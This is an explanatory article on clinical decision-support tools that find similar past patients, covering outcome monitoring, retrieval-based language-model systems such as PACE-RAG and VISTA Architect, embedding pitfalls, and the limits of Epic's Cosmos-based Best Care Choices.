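Input checks can catch a fault within a day, while outcome data may take a year to arrive. Staff should investigate each serious harm as soon as someone reports it, without waiting for a statistical pattern. They should also look into a very high acceptance rate, because it may be a sign of automation bias. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends logging inputs, outputs, errors and the state of the system with synchronised times. Staff need such a log to reconstruct what a doctor saw when something went wrong.

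To see how an outcome check works, suppose that the software predicted a 70% chance of blood pressure control for each of 100 patients, on the drug that each one took. It therefore expected 70 successes, but only 58 patients reached control. The standard error is

√(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 4.6 patients

so the result is 12/4.6, or about 2.6 standard errors, below the prediction. If the predictions were right, a shortfall this large would happen by chance less than once in 100 checks. But a hospital that checks 20 drugs every month makes 240 checks a year and should expect one or two false alarms of this size. Before it changes the software, it should look for a cause.

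A good first step is to check the results by subgroup. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that accuracy can look stable overall while the software performs poorly for some ethnic groups. Suppose that 80 of the 100 patients belong to the majority and 20 to a minority. The majority has 52 successes where the software predicted 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. The minority has 6 where it predicted 14, a shortfall of almost four standard errors. The software may be matching these 20 people with patients who respond differently to the drug.

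Delayed outcomes can produce a false alarm. Suppose that 200 patients started treatment and that the 100 in the check are those who have had another reading so far. Doctors tend to call back the patients they are most worried about. If 82 of the other 100 are later found to be under control, the total is 140 of 200, which matches the predicted 70%. The hospital should wait until every patient in a group has had the full follow-up period, and report how many never came back. Meanwhile, prescriptions that patients stop early can give a quicker but rougher signal.

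When doctors follow only some of the software's recommendations, the outcomes can hide errors in its predictions. Suppose the software recommends drug A to 200 patients and predicts 70% success for all of them. The true rate is 75% for the 120 sturdier patients and 45% for the 80 frail ones, for an average of 63%. Doctors follow the advice for 100 of the sturdier patients but only 20 of the frail ones. On average, 84 of these 120 patients do well, which matches the predicted 70%. The software looks perfectly calibrated because doctors rejected most of its recommendations for frail patients. A list of overrides with reasons would reveal this pattern.

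The random sample of patients whose doctors don't see the advice can also serve as a comparison group for checking whether the advice is at fault, provided that safety warnings still appear for everyone. If these patients also fall 12 points short of their predictions, the likely cause is something that affects both groups, such as a drug shortage or new blood pressure monitors. If only the patients whose doctors saw the advice fall short, the advice is the most likely cause.

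Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers have access to the model. Comparing results before and after launch is less reliable, because other policies and general trends change at the same time. Either comparison needs many patients. With 100 in each group, the margin of error for the difference in control rates is about ±14 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, a hospital would need about 1,500 patients in each group, and more if it randomises caregivers rather than patients.

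### Withdrawn drugs and switching the software off

Statistical monitoring is too slow to deal with a sudden drug withdrawal. If regulators withdrew a drug today and every patient who would have taken it got the same replacement, an order recommender with a four-month half-life would keep ranking the withdrawn drug above the replacement for four months. If it instead weighted the last four years of data equally, it would do so for two years.

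The hospital therefore needs a list of blocked drugs, separate from the learned rankings, that a pharmacist can update within minutes. The list should identify drugs by ingredient so that it also catches combination pills. Staff can then search the log for patients for whom the software recently recommended the withdrawn drug, and alert their doctors. The software should not display a success rate for the replacement until enough patients have taken it and completed their follow-up. Staff should also monitor the existing alternatives, because patients who switch to them from the withdrawn drug may be sicker than their usual users.

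For other serious faults, the hospital must be able to restore an earlier version or turn the advice off. Vaid and colleagues mention a sepsis detection model that was taken out of service because COVID-19 had changed the data it received. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* argues that monitoring is not enough without a fallback. For an order recommender, the natural fallback is the hospital's order sets, which doctors already know how to use.

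Restoring an earlier version may bring back recommendations for a drug that regulators have since withdrawn, which is another reason to keep the list of blocked drugs separate. It also leaves the results of the faulty advice in patients' records, so staff should mark the affected decision points before anyone retrains the software.

Individual clinicians can't detect most of these problems. A doctor who treats five such patients a month would see an average of 3.5 successes a month if the true rate were 70% and 2.9 if it were 58%, a difference too small to notice. Clinicians are responsible for the patient they are treating, which means checking the facts behind the advice, deciding whether to follow it, giving a reason if they reject it and reporting any harm.

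The hospital is responsible for finding patterns across patients. It should decide in advance what results will trigger an investigation or a shutdown, and give someone the authority to turn the software off at any hour. It should also tell clinicians when a new version changes the advice. If a company supplies the software, the hospital can't do most of this work without access to the logs, so the contract has to provide it.

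## Language models that retrieve similar patients

Stanford's order recommender uses coded entries, but doctors record much of what they know about a patient only in their notes. Language models have made these notes far easier to search. At Boston Children's Hospital, a system called Clinical Doppelgangers lets doctors describe the past patients they want in ordinary language. It covers more than 6,000 complex cases from the cardiac intensive care unit and can assemble a cohort within seconds to minutes, according to AWS's *Clinical doppelgangers*, a blog post by staff of the hospital and of Amazon's cloud computing business. Becker's Hospital Review dates the post to 6 January 2026.

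In the post's example, a doctor asks for patients with hypoplastic left heart who had an abnormal rhythm after a Glenn operation and responded well to pacing. Hypoplastic left heart is a birth defect in which the left side of the heart is too small to work properly, and the Glenn is one of a series of operations that reroute the blood. A language model turns the request into a series of searches, and the doctor then reviews the matching cases.

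A query like this can mislead because it includes the outcome. Suppose doctors paced 20 such patients and eight responded well. The search would return only those eight. Their records can help the doctor set the pacemaker, but they can't show that pacing failed in the other 12. To find that out, the doctor has to leave the response out of the query. Even then, the patients who did badly may have been sicker to begin with. HealthTech's *Surprising Ways AI Is Transforming Care Delivery* (2025) quotes Dinesh Rai, an engineer on the project, as saying that doctors can "know what worked in the past and what didn't", which is too strong for this reason.

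There is little evidence so far. AWS reports "very positive feedback" from clinicians but gives no figures on whether the system finds the right patients, changes decisions or improves outcomes. An 80% reduction in chart review is a target. The hospital plans to extend the system to other intensive care units and build it into the electronic record.

### From notes to a draft recommendation

Most systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant text and gives it to a language model with the question. Developers first run past patients' notes through an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so the lists for "breathless on the stairs" and "exertional dyspnoea" should be similar even though the phrases share no words.

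When a doctor asks about an index patient, the software embeds that patient's note too and looks for the closest lists, usually by cosine similarity. If every list has a length of 1, this means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. With invented lists of only three numbers, a search for "hands shake at rest", (0.8, 0.6, 0), might look like this:

| Phrase in a past record | Embedding | Similarity |
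|---|---|---|
| Resting tremor | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Hip fracture | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |

The software pastes the most similar patients' records into the language model's prompt, and the model drafts advice based on how it interprets those few pages of text. Unless the developers add a separate calculation, the system doesn't count outcomes or adjust for differences between treatment groups.

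Embeddings also represent exact facts poorly. "History of bleeding" and "no history of bleeding" can get very similar embeddings, as can potassium levels of 3.5 and 5.3. The Boston system partly avoids this problem by keeping more than 250 types of measurement in an ordinary database, which it can filter exactly, and by also scoring passages on particular words.

### PACE-RAG and the habit of repeating prescriptions

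*PACE-RAG* (Huh, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends drugs, originally for Parkinson's disease. A language model first drafts a prescription from the current note and up to three earlier visits. It then copies key phrases from the note, such as "weakness in hands". For each phrase, the software searches other patients' records and keeps up to seven with a similarity above 0.9. The 0.9 threshold has no clinical meaning in itself, because another embedding model could score the same two notes differently.

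Next, the model lists the drugs that doctors gave for that complaint. If the retrieved records don't tie any drug to the complaint, it lists none. The team added this step because a model that reads whole records tends to copy their most common drugs. Finally, the model revises its draft under three rules. It keeps the patient's current drugs by default, adds a drug only if the similar cases strongly support it, and removes one only if the note documents harm or a contraindication.

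The team tested the system on patients drawn from a Korean hospital's data on 947 people with Parkinson's disease, and on about 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, an American hospital database. No patient appeared in both the library and the test set. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for how closely the recommended drugs matched the doctor's prescription. All but the first row use the same small language model, Qwen3-8B.

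| Method | Parkinson's disease | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the patient's last prescription | 80.06 | 40.57 |
| Language model alone | 75.57 | 34.20 |
| Model with guidelines | 69.67 | 27.51 |
| Model with similar patients (an earlier method) | 74.86 | 41.12 |
| PACE-RAG | 80.84 | 47.22 |

In the Parkinson's data, simply giving the model similar patients made it slightly worse. PACE-RAG beat the model alone by 5.3 points but beat copying the last prescription by only 0.8, and copying was more accurate (84.8% against 82.8%). Parkinson's prescriptions evidently change little between visits, and PACE-RAG keeps current drugs by default. This default may account for much of its gain over the model alone, but the main comparisons don't separate its effect from that of the similar patients.

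Using similar patients helped more in MIMIC-IV, where both methods beat the model alone. Two systems trained specifically to recommend drugs still scored higher, at 53.8 and 57.4.

All these scores measure agreement with past prescriptions, so they can't show whether the advice was good. They also give most of their weight to drugs that nobody was thinking of changing. A more useful test would cover only visits where the doctor changed something, because copying the last prescription would never fully match the new one.

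The drug interaction rates suggest that PACE-RAG imitates doctors' habits, including bad ones. In MIMIC-IV, 5.4% of the drug pairs that the model recommended on its own could interact harmfully. With PACE-RAG, the rate was 6.4%, closer to the 7.0% in the doctors' prescriptions. In the Parkinson's data, PACE-RAG lowered the rate from 26.2% to 23.0%, close to the doctors' 23.6%.

Three Parkinson's specialists also compared PACE-RAG's answers with those of the earlier similar-patient method, without knowing which was which. They preferred PACE-RAG's answers in 43% of cases and the earlier method's in 31%. Huh and colleagues call PACE-RAG a research prototype that would need prospective testing before it is used on patients.

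### Exam questions and tumour boards

Chen, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *MED-COPILOT*, combine similar patients with 643 guidelines from the World Health Organization and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. They measured the contribution of each source with the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini:

| | MedQA exam questions | MMLU clinical questions | Overlap with the doctor's written plan |
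|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.6% | 86.8% | 0.144 |
| With similar patients | 85.1% | 91.4% | 0.159 |
| With guidelines | 87.0% | 95.2% | 0.258 |
| With both | 91.2% | 97.1% | 0.291 |

(The overlap score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards using the same words in the same order.)

Retrieving similar patients raised every score, though by only half a point on MedQA, and retrieving guidelines raised them more. In PACE-RAG's tests, however, guidelines made the model worse. The scoring probably explains much of this difference. Exam answers follow guidelines, while the past prescriptions used to score PACE-RAG follow doctors' habits, so a model scores higher when given the source that most resembles the answer key. Neither test measured patient outcomes.

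Another weakness of MED-COPILOT's library is that half of its 36,000 cases come from Synthea, a program that simulates patients. The other half come from MIMIC-IV. Simulated patients can have outcomes, unlike the cases that specialists wrote for Watson for Oncology, but those outcomes follow from rules that programmers wrote. If the rules make a drug work in 60% of patients, finding that 60% of similar simulated patients did well on it adds no evidence.

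*VISTA Architect* (Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Stanford's chest cancer tumour boards, the meetings where specialists discuss how to treat a patient. Its similar-patient search relies less on free text. It first keeps only patients who have the same type of cancer as the patient being discussed and match on whether it has spread, then scores them separately on tumour mutations, treatment history and the wording of a summary note. A language model reads the 10 to 15 best candidates, picks one to five, and explains how each differs from the patient being discussed.

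The separate scores are sensible because the right comparison depends on the question. Doctors asking about a drug's side effects in patients with a particular mutation can give mutations more weight, and doctors considering surgery after a failed treatment can give more weight to treatment history. If the language model has access to the candidates' outcomes when it chooses among them in the final step, it may favour patients whose outcomes support a particular treatment, so developers should hide the outcomes until it has chosen.

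The similar-patient search is only a demonstration, and the team did not compare advice with and without it. The system's reported accuracy of 96.4% is for extracting facts from the records of 1,180 patients, so it doesn't measure the quality of the matches.

### What closeness in text misses

The clearest evidence that similar patients can help a language model comes from a study of prognosis. In *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave a model each patient's history and five similar patients, and asked it to predict death or readmission. In one test set, the model correctly predicted 72 of 101 deaths with the similar patients and 51 without them, as calculated from the reported rates. Deaths are a better standard for judging a model's answers than past prescriptions, though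 predicting death is not the same as choosing a treatment.

The same study, from July 2026, compared ways of finding similar patients. One used an embedding of a patient's whole series of visits. Another used Jaccard similarity, which here is the share of recorded diagnoses, procedures and drugs that two patients have in common across their last two visits. Jeon and colleagues prefer exact overlap because an embedding can place conditions close together even when their risks are very different. Septic shock, for example, is closely related to sepsis but much more likely to kill.

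The argument is good, but the measured advantage is tiny. For predicting death, exact overlap scored 0.8830 and the embedding 0.8798, which means overlap caught about one more death in 395. Overlap based on the last visit alone did slightly worse than the embedding. The embedding summarised coded visits, not written notes, so the result is weak evidence about text embeddings. Still, it suggests that developers should try a simple count of shared codes, which was also about 19% faster, before they build something more elaborate.

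Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues (2026), in *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, tested text more directly. They had the Czech notes of 4,267 people with breast cancer, about 36 records for each. Three cancer specialists rated how similar 50 pairs of patients were in ten respects. The team then checked whether 42 versions of its software put the patients in the same order as the specialists, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship. The best versions averaged 0.31. Without ties, that means getting about two out of three pairs of patients in the right order, when guessing would get half. The scores for one of these versions varied widely:

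| Aspect of similarity | Correlation with the specialists |
|---|---|
| Type of treatment (such as surgery or chemotherapy) | 0.62 |
| Family history | 0.62 |
| Overall treatment strategy | 0.47 |
| Type of tumour | 0.37 |
| Allergies | 0.34 |
| Side effects | 0.23 |
| Medical history | 0.16 |
| Age | 0.15 |
| Medication | 0.15 |
| Social history | 0.05 |

The notes didn't state patients' ages, so embeddings of the notes could not have captured age. Zelina and colleagues consider the results mostly random for six of the ten aspects, including medical history, medication and side effects, which matter a great deal when choosing a drug. Sometimes a short, generic sentence such as "patient lives alone" dominated the comparison. The specialists also disagreed with each other about social history, allergies and side effects, so part of the problem is that nobody has defined similarity for these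 aspects.

The study is small, and the team acknowledges that its results lack robust statistical significance. Picking the best of 42 versions on the same 50 pairs also overstates how well that version performs. None of the ten best versions relied on a modern language model's embeddings alone. Newer embedding models might do better, but they couldn't recover ages that were never recorded.

The high score for type of treatment is a problem for a recommender, which needs to compare patients who had different treatments. Doctors write notes largely to document treatment, so the closest notes tend to belong to patients who had the same treatment as the index patient. A search for people similar to a woman on chemotherapy will return mostly women on chemotherapy and few who had anything else. Developers could reduce this problem by removing descriptions of the treatments under comparison before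 they embed the notes, while keeping descriptions of earlier treatments.

### Cohorts with names

Zheng (2026) argues in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* that nearest neighbours in an embedding are poor evidence even when the embedding is good. The group of neighbours has no definition, so a doctor can't tell what its members have in common or judge whether someone belongs in it. An embedding also uses the same notion of similarity for every question. A 75-year-old on diuretics may need one comparison group for the risk of kidney injury and another for heart failure, but a single embedding returns the same neighbours for both.

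The June 2026 proposal is for software to return a named cohort that people can inspect and edit. A doctor might see that their patient belongs with older people who caught pneumonia outside hospital, how large that group is, and how many of its members had the outcome in question. The doctor could then restrict the group to people with moderate or worse kidney disease and get new figures about as fast as a database query. The software would log the change, and would give no prediction if the cohort was too small.

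Patients often fit more than one description, so the model gives each patient a probability of belonging to each cohort. The similarity of patients i and j is

s(i, j) = Σ π(c | i) × π(c | j)

where π(c | i) is the probability that patient i belongs to cohort c. Suppose the model puts Anna at 0.8 for pneumonia and 0.2 for heart failure, and Ben at 0.7 and 0.3. Their similarity is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If Carl is at 0.1 and 0.9, his similarity to Anna is only 0.26. Training pulls patients like Anna and Ben closer together in the embedding.

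Training also pushes apart "near misses", which are patients from groups that look alike but have different outcomes. This makes sense for predicting risk, but it could make treatment comparisons worse. If one group did better because it got a better drug, training would separate the patients a recommender needs to compare.

Software that names its cohorts still depends on embeddings. In Zheng's design, the software first finds the index patient's nearest neighbours and then checks which cohorts they belong to, so a poor embedding can put the patient in the wrong cohort. A doctor who reads "pneumonia in older people" beside a patient with heart failure will notice the mistake, which is much harder to do with 20 unlabelled records. This advantage depends on the names being accurate, and software that discovers its own groups may produce some that no short name fits.

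Zheng presents the framework as a perspective with five hypotheses that still need testing, including whether cohorts like these influence doctors' decisions. Zheng also accepts that a cohort's outcomes show association, not causation. A hospital could still adopt the basic idea without the new training method, by requiring any similar-patient tool to state how it defined its cohort and how many patients the cohort includes.

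### A few cases that read like evidence

PACE-RAG retrieves at most seven records for each phrase, Jeon and colleagues use five patients, and VISTA Architect ends with one to five. A success rate based on so few people is very uncertain, as it is with the smallest Atrius cohorts, but a table would at least show the number of patients. A language model may write that "similar patients generally responded well" whether it has read about seven people or 7,000.

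Adding more records to the model's instructions doesn't solve this. Jeon and colleagues found that predictions got worse with more than five similar patients, which they attribute to excessive information. More patients should make an estimate more precise, so a method whose predictions get worse with a sixth patient isn't estimating a rate in the ordinary sense. Zheng points out that even models that accept very long texts can read far fewer patients' records than a reliable estimate requires.

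A better design uses the language model to interpret the question and ordinary software to count the outcomes across every eligible patient, as in ChatRWD. The model can then describe the result, with the numbers copied directly from the calculation.

### Notes written after the outcome

Text makes leakage harder to avoid, because a note can describe events from several days. Discharge summaries are the worst case because, as Zheng notes, doctors typically write them hours or days after the events a model is supposed to predict. When Kiiskinen and colleagues tested fact extraction, they guarded against this by cutting off each record at the date of the tumour board.

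Past patients' notes can also distort the search by making it select patients partly by their outcomes. Suppose that 100 past patients looked just like the index patient on admission, and that 70 of them recovered. The full records of the other 30 describe later ventilation and organ failure, which moves their embeddings away from that of the index patient's short admission note. If 18 of the 20 nearest records belong to patients who recovered, the language model will be given a sample with a 90% recovery rate instead of 70%, even though each record is accurate.

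The remedy is to embed only the notes doctors had written by the matching decision point, and to attach the outcome after the search. Zheng suggests matching on the patient and the time together, so that a search 48 hours into a stay finds past patients as they were 48 hours into theirs. Each past patient then has many nearly identical records, so the software should use only one record per patient in any cohort.

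All this depends on correct dates. Jeon and colleagues found that the code for several earlier prediction systems had sorted hospital visits by database row number instead of date, which attached some deaths to the wrong visit. Correcting this doubled the share of patients labelled as dying in one dataset, from 5.4% to 10.8%. A similar mistake with admission and discharge dates had raised the calculated readmission rate from 21.6% to 54.8%.

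### Summaries that misstate the record

Language models also make mistakes when they condense a record. VISTA Architect got 637 of 17,700 facts wrong, or roughly one for every two patients, which is very good by the standards of the field. When the team gave language models passages from a simple keyword search instead, the models got about a third of the facts wrong in a sample of 30 patients and described previous surgery correctly for only 11.

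A low error rate adds up when the advice depends on several patients. If each of the 15 facts in a patient's summary is right 96.4% of the time and errors are independent, the whole summary is correct 58% of the time (0.964¹⁵). For an index patient and five similar ones, all six summaries are correct only about 4% of the time. Errors probably cluster in the messiest records, which would make the 4% somewhat higher, and many are harmless, such as the wrong date for a scan. But VISTA Architect got allergies wrong for about 5% of patients and current cancer treatment wrong for a similar share.

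An error in the index patient's summary usually does more harm than one in a past patient's, because it misdirects the whole search. If the summary leaves out earlier chemotherapy, every match may be someone who has never had any. The doctor should therefore confirm the main facts about the index patient before the search. Each statement about a past patient should link to the note it came from, as in VISTA Architect, and someone should regularly check a sample of these statements.

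Huh and colleagues use a stricter safeguard, which lets the model search only for phrases that appear word for word in the note. This prevents it from inventing a symptom, but the team first translated the notes from Korean into English, which could introduce errors. An exact phrase can also mislead out of context. "Chest pain" appears word for word in "denies chest pain", so the doctor needs to see the whole sentence.

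## Epic's Best Care Choices and the rules that apply to it

The systems in Boston and at Stanford each search one institution's records, while Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic record software, can search those of several hundred. Its customers can contribute to a pooled database called Cosmos, and a tool named Best Care Choices for My Patient uses it to show clinicians how similar patients responded to the treatments they are considering. Epic has 43.7% of the American market for acute-care hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), so many doctors may first encounter this kind of software through Epic.

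Howat, Martell and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* that Cosmos includes more than 300 million patients from over 330 organisations in the United States, Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. Some of these researchers work for Epic and others for hospitals that contribute data. Cosmos has about 120 times as many patients as Atrius Health had. If similar patients are equally common in both databases, a drug taken by 15 similar patients at Atrius would have been taken by about 1,800 in Cosmos. The 95% confidence interval around a 60% success rate would narrow from 36%–80% to 58%–62%.

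So pooling records largely solves the shortage of patients that the Dutch team could not overcome. It does not address confounding by indication, and it creates new problems because hospitals treat, measure and code differently.

### From a pilot to nearly 60 organisations

Epic announced a pilot for high blood pressure in *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022). In Healthcare Innovation's *Epic to Pilot Decision Support Tools Using Real-World Data*, Johnston Thayer, a nurse and informatics director at Epic, gave the example of an invented patient, Charlie, newly diagnosed with high blood pressure. His doctor would see how Cosmos patients with similar ages, other illnesses and earlier treatments had fared on each drug, including whether their blood pressure fell and by how much. The results would appear first on a separate website and later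 inside the patient's record.

Fierce Healthcare reported that nearly 60 organisations had the tool by August 2026. This figure doesn't measure how many doctors open it or how often it changes a prescription. The tool now covers diagnosis as well as treatment. In TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026), Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said it shows how common a diagnosis is among similar patients, and whether another diagnosis is more common in people with the same symptoms. The clinician can then compare the treatments those patients received.

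According to the same article, early users sometimes found that the most common drug was not the best one for a certain type of patient. A good recommender would produce findings like this, but so would confounding by indication.

Epic's public website, *Cosmos*, describes the output as "insights" that doctors use alongside their own expertise. Other descriptions are less cautious. In Becker's Hospital Review's *1 health system's path to Epic EHR excellence*, Mark Mabus, a senior doctor at Parkview Health in Indiana, said doctors can show patients why the tool recommends a treatment. In WisBusiness' *Epic rolling out personalized care data tool this summer*, Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president, suggested that a doctor could look up which drug had led to the fewest strokes or heart attacks in similar patients, adding, "maybe we'll pick that medication instead". Epic's *Overview of Cosmos*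 (2023) promises to show "what's worked best for similar patients" and lists deciding whether to operate as a possible use. "Worked best" is a claim about cause and effect, and a table of past outcomes can't support it without a fair comparison.

Doctors can use a related but more modest feature, Look-Alikes, when a patient has a very rare disease or puzzling symptoms. It helps them find and talk to other doctors who have treated someone similar. Doctors used it 25,000 times in the year to August 2026. Like the Trier display that named colleagues, it lets a doctor ask about things that no database recorded. The software doesn't compare outcomes, so it can't produce a misleading success rate. The conversation can still mislead, since a doctor may remember one patient's recovery vividly and credit the wrong drug.

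### What Epic has not explained in public

Thayer listed age, other illnesses and previous treatments as things that make Charlie unusual, and Faulkner called the matches medically and demographically similar. Neither description is detailed enough to define a match. On its Cosmos website, Epic doesn't explain which features count, how much weight each gets, whether any must match exactly, how many matches a drug needs before it appears, or whether the software adjusts for differences between treatment groups. The company may tell its customers more.

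The Atrius team published nearly all of this, so outsiders can see that the team measured follow-up differently for patients who changed drugs, and can work out which way that probably biased the results. Epic has not made enough public for anyone to check Best Care Choices for a similar mistake.

In a 2024 opinion article for STAT, Saurabh Gombar, who helped run Stanford's consultation service, warned about tools of this type without naming Epic. In his invented example, a man's blood pressure is still high after six months on a low dose of losartan. The software finds 10,000 "similar" patients and compares about six treatments. Hydrochlorothiazide comes out best, so the doctor adds it, and the man's blood pressure falls. A year later he has gout, which drugs of that class make more likely.

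Gombar blames an automatic definition of similarity, made without the doctor's input on what mattered about this patient. He also thinks the software may have combined different decision points. If it counts every time a person's blood pressure was uncontrolled, he expects the most intensive treatment to show the best control and also the most side effects. The display in his example also lacked confidence intervals, and the records behind it needed cleaning.

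These objections are sound, and some applied to the Atrius tool, which counted every visit with uncontrolled blood pressure, although it did match patients on their current drugs. The gout example is less convincing, because one bad outcome doesn't show that the choice was wrong. A drug that prevents several strokes for each case of gout may still be the right one. The display's real fault was omitting gout and the option of raising the losartan dose. Gombar also has a commercial interest, because his company, Atropos Health, sells a more elaborate version of the same kind of evidence.

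There is just as little public evidence that Best Care Choices works. On its website, Epic reports no test of whether the tool's matches are good, its comparisons are fair or its users' patients do better. Epic counts 269 publications that used Cosmos data, but a good study of kidney transplants, for example, is not evidence that the tool picks the right blood pressure drug. Howat and colleagues write more generally that hospitals and Epic are still developing and evaluating decision support based on Cosmos, and that such tools need validation and local adaptation before use.

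Independent tests of Epic's older prediction models are a good reason not to rely on the company's own figures. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 independent studies covering 2.3 million patients. On average, the models' discrimination was worse than Epic had reported, and the sepsis model scored only 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic replied that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models, and that four health systems have since validated the current sepsis model. None of the models in the review compares treatments, so their scores don't apply to Best Care Choices.

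### Comet

Epic has also built a model that predicts a patient's future without looking up similar patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) introduces this model, Comet, which works like a language model but with medical events in place of words. Its developers trained it on 115 billion diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and other events from Cosmos. Given a patient's record, it generates a likely next event, then another, until it has produced a possible future. Repeating this many times gives a probability. If 18 of 100 simulated futures include a return to hospital within a month, the predicted risk is 18%.

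*Epic Launches Comet* (Pennic, 2025) reports that Comet beat single-purpose models in most of 78 tests. Comet could easily be turned into a treatment recommender by adding drug A to a patient's record, simulating 100 futures, and repeating this with drug B. But confounding by indication would distort the comparison, because Comet learned what usually follows a prescription.

Epic (2026) describes Curiosity, a newer family of models also trained on Cosmos. Twenty organisations were testing it in August 2026, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027. In a preliminary study of 3,000 emergency patients with abdominal pain, Yale researchers found that it predicted hospital admissions after a return visit better than a conventional model did. Again, the study tested prediction, not the choice of treatment.

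### Who is missing from 300 million records

Howat and colleagues compared American patients in Cosmos with the census and found the two broadly similar. Some groups differ a good deal, though:

| Group | Share of American patients in Cosmos | Share in the census figures |
|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.0% | 2.5% |
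| Under 15 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| 75 or over | 13.7% | 6.7% |

These percentages leave out patients whose details nobody recorded. Ethnicity is missing for 20% of all Cosmos patients and 12.5% are recorded as Hispanic, so the true Hispanic share could be anything from 12.5% to about 33%.

Asian patients make up only 4% of Cosmos, but that is about 12 million people, plenty to compare common blood pressure drugs. The gaps matter more for narrower questions. *Epidemiology of Cancer‐Associated Venous Thromboembolism Across the United States*, a Cosmos study of blood clots in 1.6 million people with cancer, had a higher share of White patients and lower shares of Asian and Hispanic patients than national estimates. In *Age, Rather Than Social Vulnerability, Is Associated With Disparities in Prescription Patterns*, which covers inflammatory bowel disease, 93.4% of the patients lived in urban areas.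 The success rate of a drug that requires a clinic visit every eight weeks may be of little help to a rural patient who lives three hours from an infusion clinic.

Missing outcomes are a bigger worry than missing people. Cosmos contains only care documented in Epic's software, and 63% of its patients have records from only one organisation. Suppose that 10% of patients on each of two drugs have a heart attack within five years. Drug A is popular in cities where every hospital uses Epic, so Cosmos includes 90% of the heart attacks among patients taking it. Drug B is popular where many people go to a hospital with other software, so Cosmos includes only 60%. The display would show a heart attack rate of 9% for drug A and 6% for drug B, and drug B would seem to prevent a third of heart attacks.

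Long-term comparisons like the one Lindemann described are the most vulnerable to this. Only 39% of patients have records spanning five years or more. Howat and colleagues also warn that records often omit deaths outside hospital and whether patients took their pills.

As a partial remedy, Epic offers researchers a filter that keeps only patients with at least two face-to-face visits within two years. This removes people who visited once and whose later health is unknown. It also removes people who rarely see a doctor, who may most need a drug that works without close supervision.

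### Similar hospitals instead of similar patients

Before a hospital's data enters Cosmos, staff translate its local codes into shared ones. Epic then checks the result against set limits. For example, more than 95% of hospital stays must have an admission time, and fewer than 1% may end before the patient was born. These checks catch broken data, but two hospitals may still record the same illness differently.

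That difference can distort any similarity measure. For example, an index patient's record might have codes for high blood pressure, diabetes, obesity and sleep apnoea. A man at another hospital has the same four conditions, but his doctors mention obesity and sleep apnoea only in their notes, which Cosmos doesn't collect. He shares two of the four coded conditions, so his Jaccard similarity is 0.5. A woman at the index patient's hospital doesn't have diabetes but has the other three conditions, all coded, so her similarity is 0.75. The software would rank her as the closer match because her hospital codes obesity and sleep apnoea, even though diabetes can affect which blood pressure drug a patient should take.

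Long (2026) warns of the same problem in a December review of clustering, a method that sorts patients into groups that aren't defined in advance. In medical records, the groups can reflect where the data came from instead of real differences between patients.

State and local laws require some organisations to withhold certain data from Cosmos, such as HIV status. A patient with HIV at one of these organisations looks in Cosmos like someone without it. A doctor whose index patient has HIV could therefore get matches who don't have the disease, or miss patients who do. This matters because some HIV drugs interact badly with common medicines.

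Hospitals can also act as a confounder. Suppose that two drugs work equally well, but the hospitals that prefer drug A let patients rest and take several blood pressure readings, while those that prefer drug B take one hurried reading, which tends to be higher:

| | Under control on drug A | Under control on drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with careful readings | 560 of 800 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
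| Hospitals with hurried readings | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| All hospitals | 660 of 1,000 (66%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |

Drug A appears 12 points better because of how nurses used the cuff. Matching patients on age, illnesses and past drugs would not help. Comparing the drugs within each hospital and then averaging the results would remove the gap, but this requires knowing which hospital each record came from. To protect privacy, Epic removed that information in 2023 from the version of Cosmos that researchers can analyse record by record. Epic runs the database and may be able to make this correction itself. It hasn't stated on its Cosmos website whether Best Care Choices does so.

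In a database this large, even a small bias can look highly significant, which Howat and colleagues call the "big data paradox". Their example is a disease that seems to become more common when only billing practices have changed.

Epic's *Cosmos Publication Checklist* (2024) gives researchers good advice on avoiding these mistakes. It advises them to check whether hospitals use a field inconsistently, look for known faults in the data, and consider asking a second team to answer the same question without seeing their methods. A doctor doesn't have time to do any of this in a ten-minute visit. If these checks are necessary before researchers publish a result, someone should also make them before a doctor is shown one while prescribing.

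### Patients with rare conditions

Patients with rare diseases have the most to gain from a pool of 300 million records, but they are also the easiest to identify. Suppose a disease affects one person in ten million, so that Cosmos contains about 30 people with it. There are about 160 combinations of sex and year of birth. If each were equally likely, about 25 of the 30 patients would be the only one with their combination. A neighbour with access to Cosmos who knew someone's diagnosis, sex and age could find that person's record and read the rest of it.

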